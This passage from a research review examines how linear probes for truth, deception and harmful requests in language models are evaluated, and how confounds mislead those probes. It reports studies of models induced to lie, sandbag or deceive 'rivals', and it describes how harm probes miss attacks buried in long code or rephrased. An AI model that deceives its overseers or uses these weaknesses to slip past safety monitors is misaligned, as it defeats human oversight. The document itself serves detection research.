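Most of the R² of 0.98 between the Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC follows from the definition of the cosine, so it is weaker evidence about how models represent truth than it appears. The cosine's numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the cosine is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The probe trained on the test dataset is nearly perfect there, so its scores closely approximate the labels. A probe whose scores correlate with the labels will have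 a high AUROC.

In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, work out why the relation is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. With equally large classes and bell-shaped scores, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the comparison probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both curves flatten as s grows, and the two bends nearly cancel:

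| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The follow-up found the same relation across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including ones on gender and general language tasks. R² was at least 0.93, except when the comparison probe was a difference of means, where it fell to 0.79. Al Zami and colleagues also found a better fit with the Mahalanobis version than with the ordinary cosine (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), though the fit was weaker than in the follow-up.

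Using the measure to predict transfer requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those labels can compute the AUROC directly. The measure is mainly useful for correcting conclusions drawn from the angles between probes. Two nearly perpendicular probes may give almost the same scores on the relevant data, so perpendicularity is weak evidence that a model has separate concepts of truth.

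### When a better direction was available

A probe can also fail to transfer even when a better one could have been trained on the same data. For example, a probe that computes the score T + 1.5N, where T is truth and N is the confound, does badly on data where the two differ, even if the activation also contains a direction for T alone.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for deception directions that transfer better in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. To improve transfer, they selected a small set from the training data's first 100 *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most raised the AUROC on the new dataset.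 They always fitted the probe's weights on the training data.

The search stopped after 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on a test in which the model reports on its insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new datasets themselves reached 0.936 and 0.869. The original probe could use all these components but gave too much weight to others. Keeping only its most heavily weighted components did not improve transfer.

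The search used labels from the new dataset, so these figures are an upper bound on what a builder could achieve without those labels, although Yoo and Skapars measured the figures on target examples that the search had not used. They also ran the search separately for each dataset, and only five components appeared in more than one of the selected sets. The search therefore found a good direction for each new kind of deception, which is a weaker result than finding one direction that is good for all of them.

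Yoo and Skapars chose components without target labels by having a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component and rate how likely the contrast was to carry over to other kinds of deception. Using the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC to 0.881 for insider trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the upper bound. For sandbagging, the AUROC rose to only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. These results come from one model and one training set.

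Some transfer failures have little to do with the direction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were trained on short prompts, but users can also put a request inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attack requests in short prompts and 99% in long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% and 88%.

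Averaging the probe's scores across tokens explains most of this. Suppose every token of a harmful request scores 5 and every token of ordinary code scores −1. A 200-token request averages 5 on its own, but if it appears among 900,000 tokens of code, the average for the whole input is almost exactly −1, even though every harmful token still scores 5.

Kramár and colleagues kept the linear probe but scored each text by the highest value of a moving average along it. Trained only on short prompts, this probe missed under 2% of long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A probe that applied attention within windows of ten tokens and used the highest-scoring window was a better compromise. It was also trained only on short prompts, and it missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training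 the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

### How the choice of datasets shapes the result

Natarajan and colleagues asked which decisions in building a deception probe matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, using the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Each probe learned to distinguish the same factual statements under an honest and a dishonest system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation). They varied the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, then tested every probe on examples from three richer deception datasets.

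The pair of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers of Gemma. Still, the wording of an instruction strongly affects what a probe learns, even when the statements are identical.

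The best prompt also varied between datasets. Across ten datasets, a probe trained with the standard prompts averaged 0.689, and the probe that did best on a small validation sample averaged 0.721. Choosing the best prompt separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because it comes from trying many probes on each dataset and reporting the best score. The largest gain was on a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. The standard probe scored 0.374 on this set, worse than chance, while a probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

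Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and use a probe for each. This is sensible for probes trained on one pair of prompts, but it leaves open whether a single probe trained on many pairs could detect all of those kinds. Ying and colleagues tested something closer to that.

The choice of test set can matter just as much. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, again using true facts under honest and deceptive system prompts. Three had a perfect AUROC on held-out facts. The best probe reached 0.992 on a dataset called AI Liar, but none exceeded 0.706 on another called Roleplaying.

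Both datasets were new to the probes, but AI Liar resembles the training data in that its honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer, and only the system prompt makes one of them deceptive. In Roleplaying, the prompt and question stay the same and the answer changes. A probe that detects how a system prompt frames a conversation can therefore do well on AI Liar without detecting anything about the answer. If Bajwa and Poesio had used only AI Liar, they would have reported that the probe generalises. Model size may also affect performance on Roleplaying, since Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers reached 0.964 on it with a 70-billion-parameter model. AI Liar also has only 54 examples.

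A probe with a high AUROC on a new dataset may still not be a usable detector. One of the probes that Al Zami and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.936 on lies in which the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Yet at the benchmark's threshold, set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies.

### Confounds that every dataset shares

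Successful transfer rules out confounds that differ between the datasets, but not confounds that they share. For example, if truth and the confound N agree 90% of the time in every dataset, T + 1.5N keeps its AUROC of 0.99 in every cell of the grid.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive answers by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using twelve facts in each of three domains (geography, science and history). A probe trained on any one domain had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. This result could reflect the prompts rather than a general deception direction, because every lie followed a prompt that set up a fiction game and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected the game would score just as well. Nyoma points this out and says that a stricter test would train on one format for producing lies and test on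 another.

In another experiment in the same paper, Nyoma applied probes to models from other families. The average AUROC was 0.933 when the lie format stayed the same and 0.821 when it changed. The probes evidently detected something common to both formats, but the drop suggests that some of their earlier success came from the format.

Less obvious confounds can be present in every dataset in a literature. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements so that the models were likely to have learned which were true. As they acknowledge, their experiments therefore can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". The two coincide in their datasets about cities, numbers and Spanish words, so even perfect transfer between those datasets wouldn't show which one a probe detects.

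Al Zami and colleagues found a direction that captures a pattern shared across six datasets and transfers better than ordinary probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play deceptive and honest characters, then took the difference between its average activations in the two kinds of role. This method needed no labelled lies. The direction's average AUROC across the six datasets was 0.916, against 0.732 for ordinary probes tested on datasets they weren't trained on. On the dataset where the model denies knowledge it has, the direction's AUROC was 0.912.

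In that dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, without looking inside the model, has an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only lies and honest replies with exactly the same text, "I do not know the answer." The role-play direction's AUROC fell to 0.721, within the range they got from random directions on the same examples (up to 0.733).

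Random directions can probably do so well because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so their activations differ for reasons unrelated to lying. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore too low a baseline for this test. On this dataset, the apparent transfer came largely from the words of the reply, which became clear only in a comparison that held those words fixed. The wording of denials does not explain the direction's success elsewhere, since the direction averaged 0.917 with this dataset left out.

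## Test sets in which the concept and its confounds disagree

Whether a transfer test separates a concept from its confounds depends partly on luck. A conflict test depends less on luck, because the researcher uses examples where the concept and a named confound disagree, and checks which of the two the probe's scores match. If both attributes are binary, an AUROC near 1 means the probe's ranking matches the concept, and an AUROC near 0 means it matches the confound.

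Negating statements is a simple way to make truth and likelihood disagree. When Marks and Tegmark prompted Llama 2 70B with "The city of Paris is not in", the model rated France as the most probable country to come next.

### Pairing a conflict test with an agreement test

A probe can pass a conflict test without tracking the concept at all. As before, let T stand for truth and N for likelihood, each 0 or 1. A probe that computes −N ranks unlikely statements above likely ones. In a conflict test every true statement is unlikely and every false one is likely, so this probe has a perfect AUROC even though it ignores truth. It gets everything wrong on new examples in which truth and likelihood agree:

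| Score | AUROC where T and N agree | AUROC where T and N disagree |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 0 |
| −N | 0 | 1 |
| T + 1.5N | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 1 |

A researcher therefore needs both tests. Even together, they miss a weak dependence on the confound, such as T + 0.5N. That dependence shows up only if N changes while T stays the same.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied what RoBERTa, an older language model, learns from ambiguous data. In one task, every training sentence whose main verb ended in "-ing" contained the word "the", and no other training sentence did. After fine-tuning the model to tell these sentences from the rest, the researchers tested it on one set of sentences where the two cues conflicted and another where they agreed. Both sets used new sentence patterns. Since either cue gave the right answer on the second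 set, a failure there would have meant that the model couldn't cope with the new patterns.

Warstadt and colleagues also checked beforehand that a model could learn each cue separately. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on little text could learn the grammatical cues but tended to follow surface cues, such as the presence of "the", when the training data allowed either. The standard version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical cues more often. Yoo and Skapars's deception probes failed in a similar way to the versions with little pretraining.

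### The truth and the prescribed answer

An obvious confound for a lie detector is the answer the model is about to give. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, the error was to make the first digit of the sum one too high. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts can learn to read either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same on those prompts.

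Mallen and colleagues then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. The probes usually matched the correct answer in the middle layers, but their behaviour was harder to predict in later layers. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu reduced this problem to a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, under a code that changes on every trial. If L stands for 0 and K for 1, a pair of trials looks like this:

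| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal. Training a probe to predict one is therefore exactly the same computation as training it to predict the other, and it produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. No number of held-out ally trials can show which of the two the probe reads. (The changing code prevents the same problem with the letters.)

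On rival trials the bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to one. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two rival trials with a bit of 1, and scores of 0.3 and 0.9 to two with a bit of 0. As a truth detector it orders one of the four pairs correctly (0.4 above 0.3), for an AUROC of 0.25. As a detector of the prescribed answer it orders the other three correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. An AUROC close to 0 for truth is therefore equivalent to an AUROC close to 1 for the prescribed answer.

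Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B on the game, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The trained model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At its final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the secret bit.

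The second probe had about 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the first, and only the second probe's training data included rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. But the extra data alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because more ally trials would have left the labels just as ambiguous.

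More importantly, the score of 1.000 covers only rival trials. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' AUROCs on held-out ally trials, where the concept and the prescribed answer agree. A probe that tracked the prescribed answer with its sign reversed would also score 1.000 on rival trials. This is unlikely because the mixed probes were fitted on both kinds of trial, and a reversed probe would misclassify every ally example in its training data.

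When a concept and its confound are perfectly aliased in the training data, a probe may follow either one. In the middle layers of the same Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe tracked the truth, as the work of Mallen and colleagues would suggest, and it reversed only in later layers. A score below chance is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the truth. Llama and Mistral models trained on the game learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 at the final layer. These probes were also fitted to aliased data, so a score above chance is weak evidence that the training data identified the truth.

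The prompt also states the secret bit, so a probe may only be finding a copy of it. In a harder version, the model must work out the bit from a comparison, such as whether one queue is shorter than another. On this version, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and later rose to 1.000. In the trained Gemma model, a probe could read the stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the mixed probe found something the model had computed. But Jayabahu's three attempts to train a model to play the harder version failed, and the instructed models lied to rivals only some of the time.

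### Refitting a probe or keeping it frozen

To compare prompts or stages of a model's training, a researcher can fit a new probe for each or apply one frozen probe to all of them. Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B with no special training, using 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Fitting a new probe on the ally trials for each wording gave AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000. The lowest scores made it look as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth.

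Jayabahu then fitted one probe on the ally trials of a fifteenth wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Its scores ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. Truth could still be read from the same direction under that wording, but refitting had produced a different direction that worked equally well on ally trials.

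The model's behaviour did not explain the spread either. Under two of the wordings, it lied to rivals at almost the same rate, about 80%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can miss information that has moved to another direction. When Jayabahu applied directions fitted on the stated bit to the task in which the model must work out the bit, the AUROC fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on that task reached 1.000. However, a refitted probe's score can change because the activations changed or because the fit did, and freezing the probe rules out the second cause. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores.

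### Correct answers that the model rejects

Truth can also conflict with the model's own opinion. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer maths problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. For questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, Lu picked one correct and one incorrect answer and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The conflict cases are the correct answers the model confidently rejected and the wrong answers it confidently endorsed.

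Lu took the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers in one subject and applied this direction to the conflict cases in the other, where the model had endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. For every model, and whichever subject the direction came from, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher than the rejected correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. The labels used to find the direction marked only whether each answer was correct, and the activations came from before the model was asked for its opinion.

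This is partly due to how Lu selected the cases. They are answers that the model confidently misjudges, so the information it has about them probably supports the wrong judgement, and a probe can read only that information. Lu notes that the cases do not show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use.

A lie detector might do better to follow the model's opinion of whether a statement is true, because an honest mistake is not a lie. That opinion is close to the concept a lie detector is meant to measure, although it is a confound when the goal is to catch errors.

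### Lie detectors and role-play

In role-play, the facts conflict with what a character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski and colleagues, tests existing probes in this case. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, which gave 8,916 answers. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a Party member from Orwell's *1984* and an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth.

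Von Klinski and colleagues first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it. A probe can do well on this test by recognising the system prompt, because every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's. They therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In this *shared-persona* test, a self-declared conspiracy theorist affirms the Moon landing in one example and denies it in the other. The true answer is the less likely one and breaks the instruction to play the character.

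Three smaller test sets each target one possible confound:

- *Likelihood.* The model takes part in a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, another wrong answer is more likely than a right one.
- *Persona belief.* The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- *Compliance.* The prompt demands a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]". Other examples demand round brackets.

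The researchers tested eight earlier probes, a version of one of them adapted to chat, and a new probe of their own. Their AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B include the following:

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
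| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
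| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well on the original prompts, but several did much worse in the shared-persona test. A possible explanation is that probes are less accurate on answers the model would not have given in that context. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, where the false answer is the out-of-place one. The ten probes averaged 0.798 there, against 0.676 after the character's prompt, so inserting an answer is not enough to explain the drop.

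On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4. The probe trained on true and false statements scored 0.105, so about 90% of the time it ranked a wrong answer in the correct brackets above a correct answer in the wrong brackets.

The exception is the probe built from "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956. When both answers came after the assistant's prompt, where the true answer is also the likely and compliant one, this probe scored 0.090. It was ranking answers backwards, which gives a high score when truth and compliance conflict. A conflict test therefore needs an agreement test alongside it.

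The compliance results varied more on the Gemma models. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4.

### Training on examples that break the correlation

The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues is an ordinary logistic regression with different training data, which includes simple true and false statements, their negations, and questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. For example, the prompt says to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers inserted both "Yes" and "No" as answers and labelled each according to whether it was true. Giving the true answer here means disobeying the prompt, so that answer is very unlikely, whereas among the simple statements the true version follows the request to state a fact.

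Questions with forced wrong answers account for most of the improvement. A probe trained on statements about cities and Spanish words scored 0.885 on the shared-persona test and 0.105 on compliance. Adding these questions, on the same two topics, raised the scores to 0.975 and 1.000.

As the researchers say, the perfect scores on the three small test sets are unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove those confounds. The role-play results are better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. The probe also did well both when truth conflicted with likelihood, in the shared-persona test, and when the two mostly agreed, in the original prompts, which it could not have done by tracking low likelihood instead of truth.

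The new probe averaged at least 0.900 across the three models on both role-play tests, which no earlier probe did. It scored lowest on fictional worlds. On Gemma 3, its score for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.693 in the shared-persona test. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about such worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

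### Whose beliefs make a statement a lie

All these scores depend on how one defines a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues say a model lies when it contradicts what it would say as the default assistant, even if the statement fits the character it is playing. They use this definition because a falsehood can do a user the same harm whatever led the model to produce it.

In its instructions for an AI judge, *Did you lie?* instead defines a lie by what the assistant believes at the time. If playing a flat-earther temporarily changes what the model believes, the two definitions give opposite labels. Saying that the Earth is round would then be the lie, much as a true statement is in expectation-inverted lying. With the labels reversed, the "Did you lie?" probe's score of 0.328 in the shared-persona test would become 0.672.

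Drawing on *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a critic could object that a false statement isn't deceptive when the audience knows it is false, as with actors and novelists. A user who asks a model to play a flat-earther has not been deceived when it says the earth is flat, and a detector that flags every such answer would be a nuisance in any product that allows fiction.

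The other objection is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. A statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say may therefore be sincere in its context.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, offer some support for using default beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and applied truth probes to claims those figures would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Prompting changed the model's answers but had little effect on the claims' probe scores. Even fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average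 score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

The prompts still raised false claims that the character would have believed relative to false claims that the character would have rejected, and did so for all 15 characters. The argument is also close to circular, because it needs a truth probe that doesn't follow the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe that was trained on similar statements, and also read each statement's final token, scored only 0.607 in the shared-persona test.

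This dispute does not affect the compliance results, because choosing between "(13)" and "[11]" does not depend on any character's beliefs. A probe that prefers the wrong answer there is a poor lie detector on either definition. But the dataset cannot show that the new probe reads the assistant's beliefs in particular. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so the assistant's beliefs match the facts on all the remaining questions. Examples like Lu's conflict cases could separate the two.

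### Confounds that nobody has named

A conflict test can rule out only the confounds that someone thought to include. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 on the shared-persona test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain to be found. The model may answer the follow-up question in character, so that a flat-earther who has just called the Earth round admits to lying. The same probe scored 0.991 on Llama when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

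The examples in a conflict test are also deliberately unusual. Few users will run a quiz that rewards wrong answers, so a probe's low score on one doesn't measure how often it will be wrong in ordinary use. A probe that scores well may later stop working if the model is optimised against it.

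## Editing one attribute of the input at a time

To detect a weak dependence on a confound, as in the score T + 0.5N, a researcher has to change the confound alone, which in ordinary text means rewriting part of the passage. Suppose a probe should measure how a restaurant reviewer felt about the service. The researcher can turn the reviewer's praise of the food into a complaint, leave the remarks about the waiters unchanged, and run both versions through the model. The score should barely change. If the researcher instead rewrites only the remarks about the waiters, the score should change a lot.

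### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have long asked for two kinds of evidence about a new test, which Campbell and Fiske (1959) named in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. *Convergent evidence* shows that the test agrees with independent measures of the same trait, and *discriminant evidence* shows that it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits.

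A classic failure is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests covered memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states. These correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness, even ones that used a different kind of task, at 0.29 to 0.40. The results therefore gave no reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate trait.

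In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a *construct*, such as a teacher's effectiveness, from its *operationalisation*, the quantity people compute in its place, such as the change in pupils' test scores. A probe's score, w·h, is one way to operationalise the construct of truth. A high AUROC on labelled statements is convergent evidence that the score measures truth. Discriminant evidence, which shows that the score isn't measuring something else, is harder to find. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 papers that measure social concepts such as bias from text, and judged that none had fully shown its measure to be distinct from things like topic and style.

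Discriminant evidence for a service score requires that the score not depend on the food when the service stays the same. An accurate score will still correlate with opinions of the food, because restaurants with good service often have good food.

### Measuring sensitivity to a confound

Klein turned this requirement into a number:

sensitivity = (average change in score when only the confound flips) / (average score of positives − average score of negatives)

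A change counts as positive if it goes in the direction that the training correlation would predict. The denominator comes from test data in which the concept and the confound are uncorrelated. Suppose reviews that praise the service average 3 and reviews that criticise it average −1, a gap of 4. If changing the food from bad to good raises the score by 2, the sensitivity is 2/4 = 0.5, meaning that a change of opinion about the food moves the "service" score half as far as a change from bad service to good. For the score T + aN, the sensitivity is a.

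Klein measured this in four settings with two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each setting and model had 70 probes (ten standard recipes at each of seven layers), fitted on data where the concept and confound agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of examples. People wrote the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset, and a language model made the others. It swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in biographies of surgeons and nurses. In product reviews, it added or removed a negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or a reference to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend").

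To catch bad edits, two language models compared the versions of each text without being told which one was the edit or what should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the concept was unchanged, the confound had changed and nothing else important had. For product reviews, a word list checked the confound, and the models also had to judge the opinion equally strong. Klein also used *placebo edits*, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much rewriting a text moves a score when neither attribute changes. The typical shift was 0.01 to 0.06.

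The table gives the range of sensitivities after training with 90% agreement. It covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Concept | Confound | Edits kept | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 86 of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
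| Negative product review | Negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

In the worst restaurant case, rewriting only the text about food moved the service probe's score 0.83 of the way to the other class. The AUROCs don't distinguish this probe from the one whose score moved 0.54 of the way. They also don't distinguish a biography probe whose score moves by 0.09 when gender is edited from one whose score moves by 0.42.

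A higher AUROC did not consistently indicate a cleaner probe. For Gemma, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity was −0.61 in the restaurant reviews, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive, but +0.38 in the biographies, where they tended to be more sensitive. Convergent evidence, here a probe's response to a change in the service itself, did not identify the cleaner probes either. Every restaurant probe close to the best AUROC responded fully to that change (by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap between classes), while sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across the three training mixtures.

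### Where the sensitivity comes from

Most of the sensitivity comes from the training data. For Qwen, the restaurant probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC had sensitivities of 0.46 to 0.89 after training with 90% agreement, 0.15 to 0.54 with 70%, and 0.02 to 0.28 with 50%. In the biographies, the range with 50% agreement was −0.04 to 0.05, about what the placebos produced.

The two product-review settings separate the training correlation from the ordinary association between concept and confound. Negations are ordinarily associated with complaints, appearing in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones. References to the writer appear in 66% and 68%, so they are not useful for predicting sentiment. When Klein selected training reviews so that each confound agreed with sentiment 90% of the time, typical probes still became more sensitive to the first person (0.12 to 0.17) than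 to negation (0.05 to 0.06). A probe can therefore pick up an attribute with no obvious connection to the concept if that attribute correlates with the training labels.

After balanced training, a probe can still respond to the confound in individual examples. On the restaurant reviews, food edits typically shifted Qwen's scores by a net 0.07, but the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, was 0.25, because shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The figure for placebo edits was 0.06, although they changed fewer words than the food edits did, so some of the difference may come from the amount of rewriting. A second cause, as in Klein's simulations, is the overlap between the model's directions for service and food, which have a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83.

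### Choosing a cleaner probe, or erasing the confound

Editing thousands of texts is laborious, so Klein tried two remedies that need labels for the confound but no edits. The first selects the probe with the highest AUROC on a conflict test instead of the highest ordinary AUROC. The second erases the confound from the activations before fitting the probe.

The erasure method calculates the difference in average activation between good-food and bad-food reviews separately for reviews that praise the service and reviews that criticise it. It then removes both directions and fits a logistic regression on what remains. With 90% agreement between food and service, the difference between all good-food and all bad-food reviews would largely be a difference in service, so removing it would remove much of the concept.

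With 90% agreement in training, the sensitivities of the chosen probes for Qwen were:

| Setting | Chosen by ordinary AUROC | Chosen by conflict AUROC | Same, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Choosing by conflict score lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, and by at most 0.007 when erased probes were available. That loss is well worth accepting for a lie detector or any other probe whose users expect the confound to behave differently later. A probe that passed the conflict test by reversing the confound would have had a clearly negative sensitivity, and none of the chosen probes did.

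Erasure still left a sensitivity of 0.34 on the restaurant reviews, possibly because the directions to erase are rough estimates. With 2,000 training reviews and 90% agreement, only about 100 in each class have the less common opinion of the food. The overlap between the two concepts also limits how much erasure can remove without damaging the other concept's direction. If two directions have a cosine of 0.83, removing one leaves only 56% of the other's length (the square root of 1 − 0.83²).

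### Changing the concept and keeping the form

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect harmful requests. They asked GPT-4o to make each harmful request harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" might become "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new version as harmless.

On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, a probe trained on harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another was 100% accurate on held-out examples. It was only 27.5% accurate on the harmless rewrites, flagging the other 72.5% as harmful. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, accuracy on the rewrites was between 8% and 37%.

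Wang and colleagues identify two surface patterns behind this. One is the *instructional pattern*, the typical phrasing and layout of requests in the harmful datasets. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to break that pattern, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 82.7% in one Gemma experiment and from 26.4% to 99.8% in the corresponding Qwen experiment. The other is *trigger words*. The probes wrongly flagged harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", as harmful 40% to 80% of the time.

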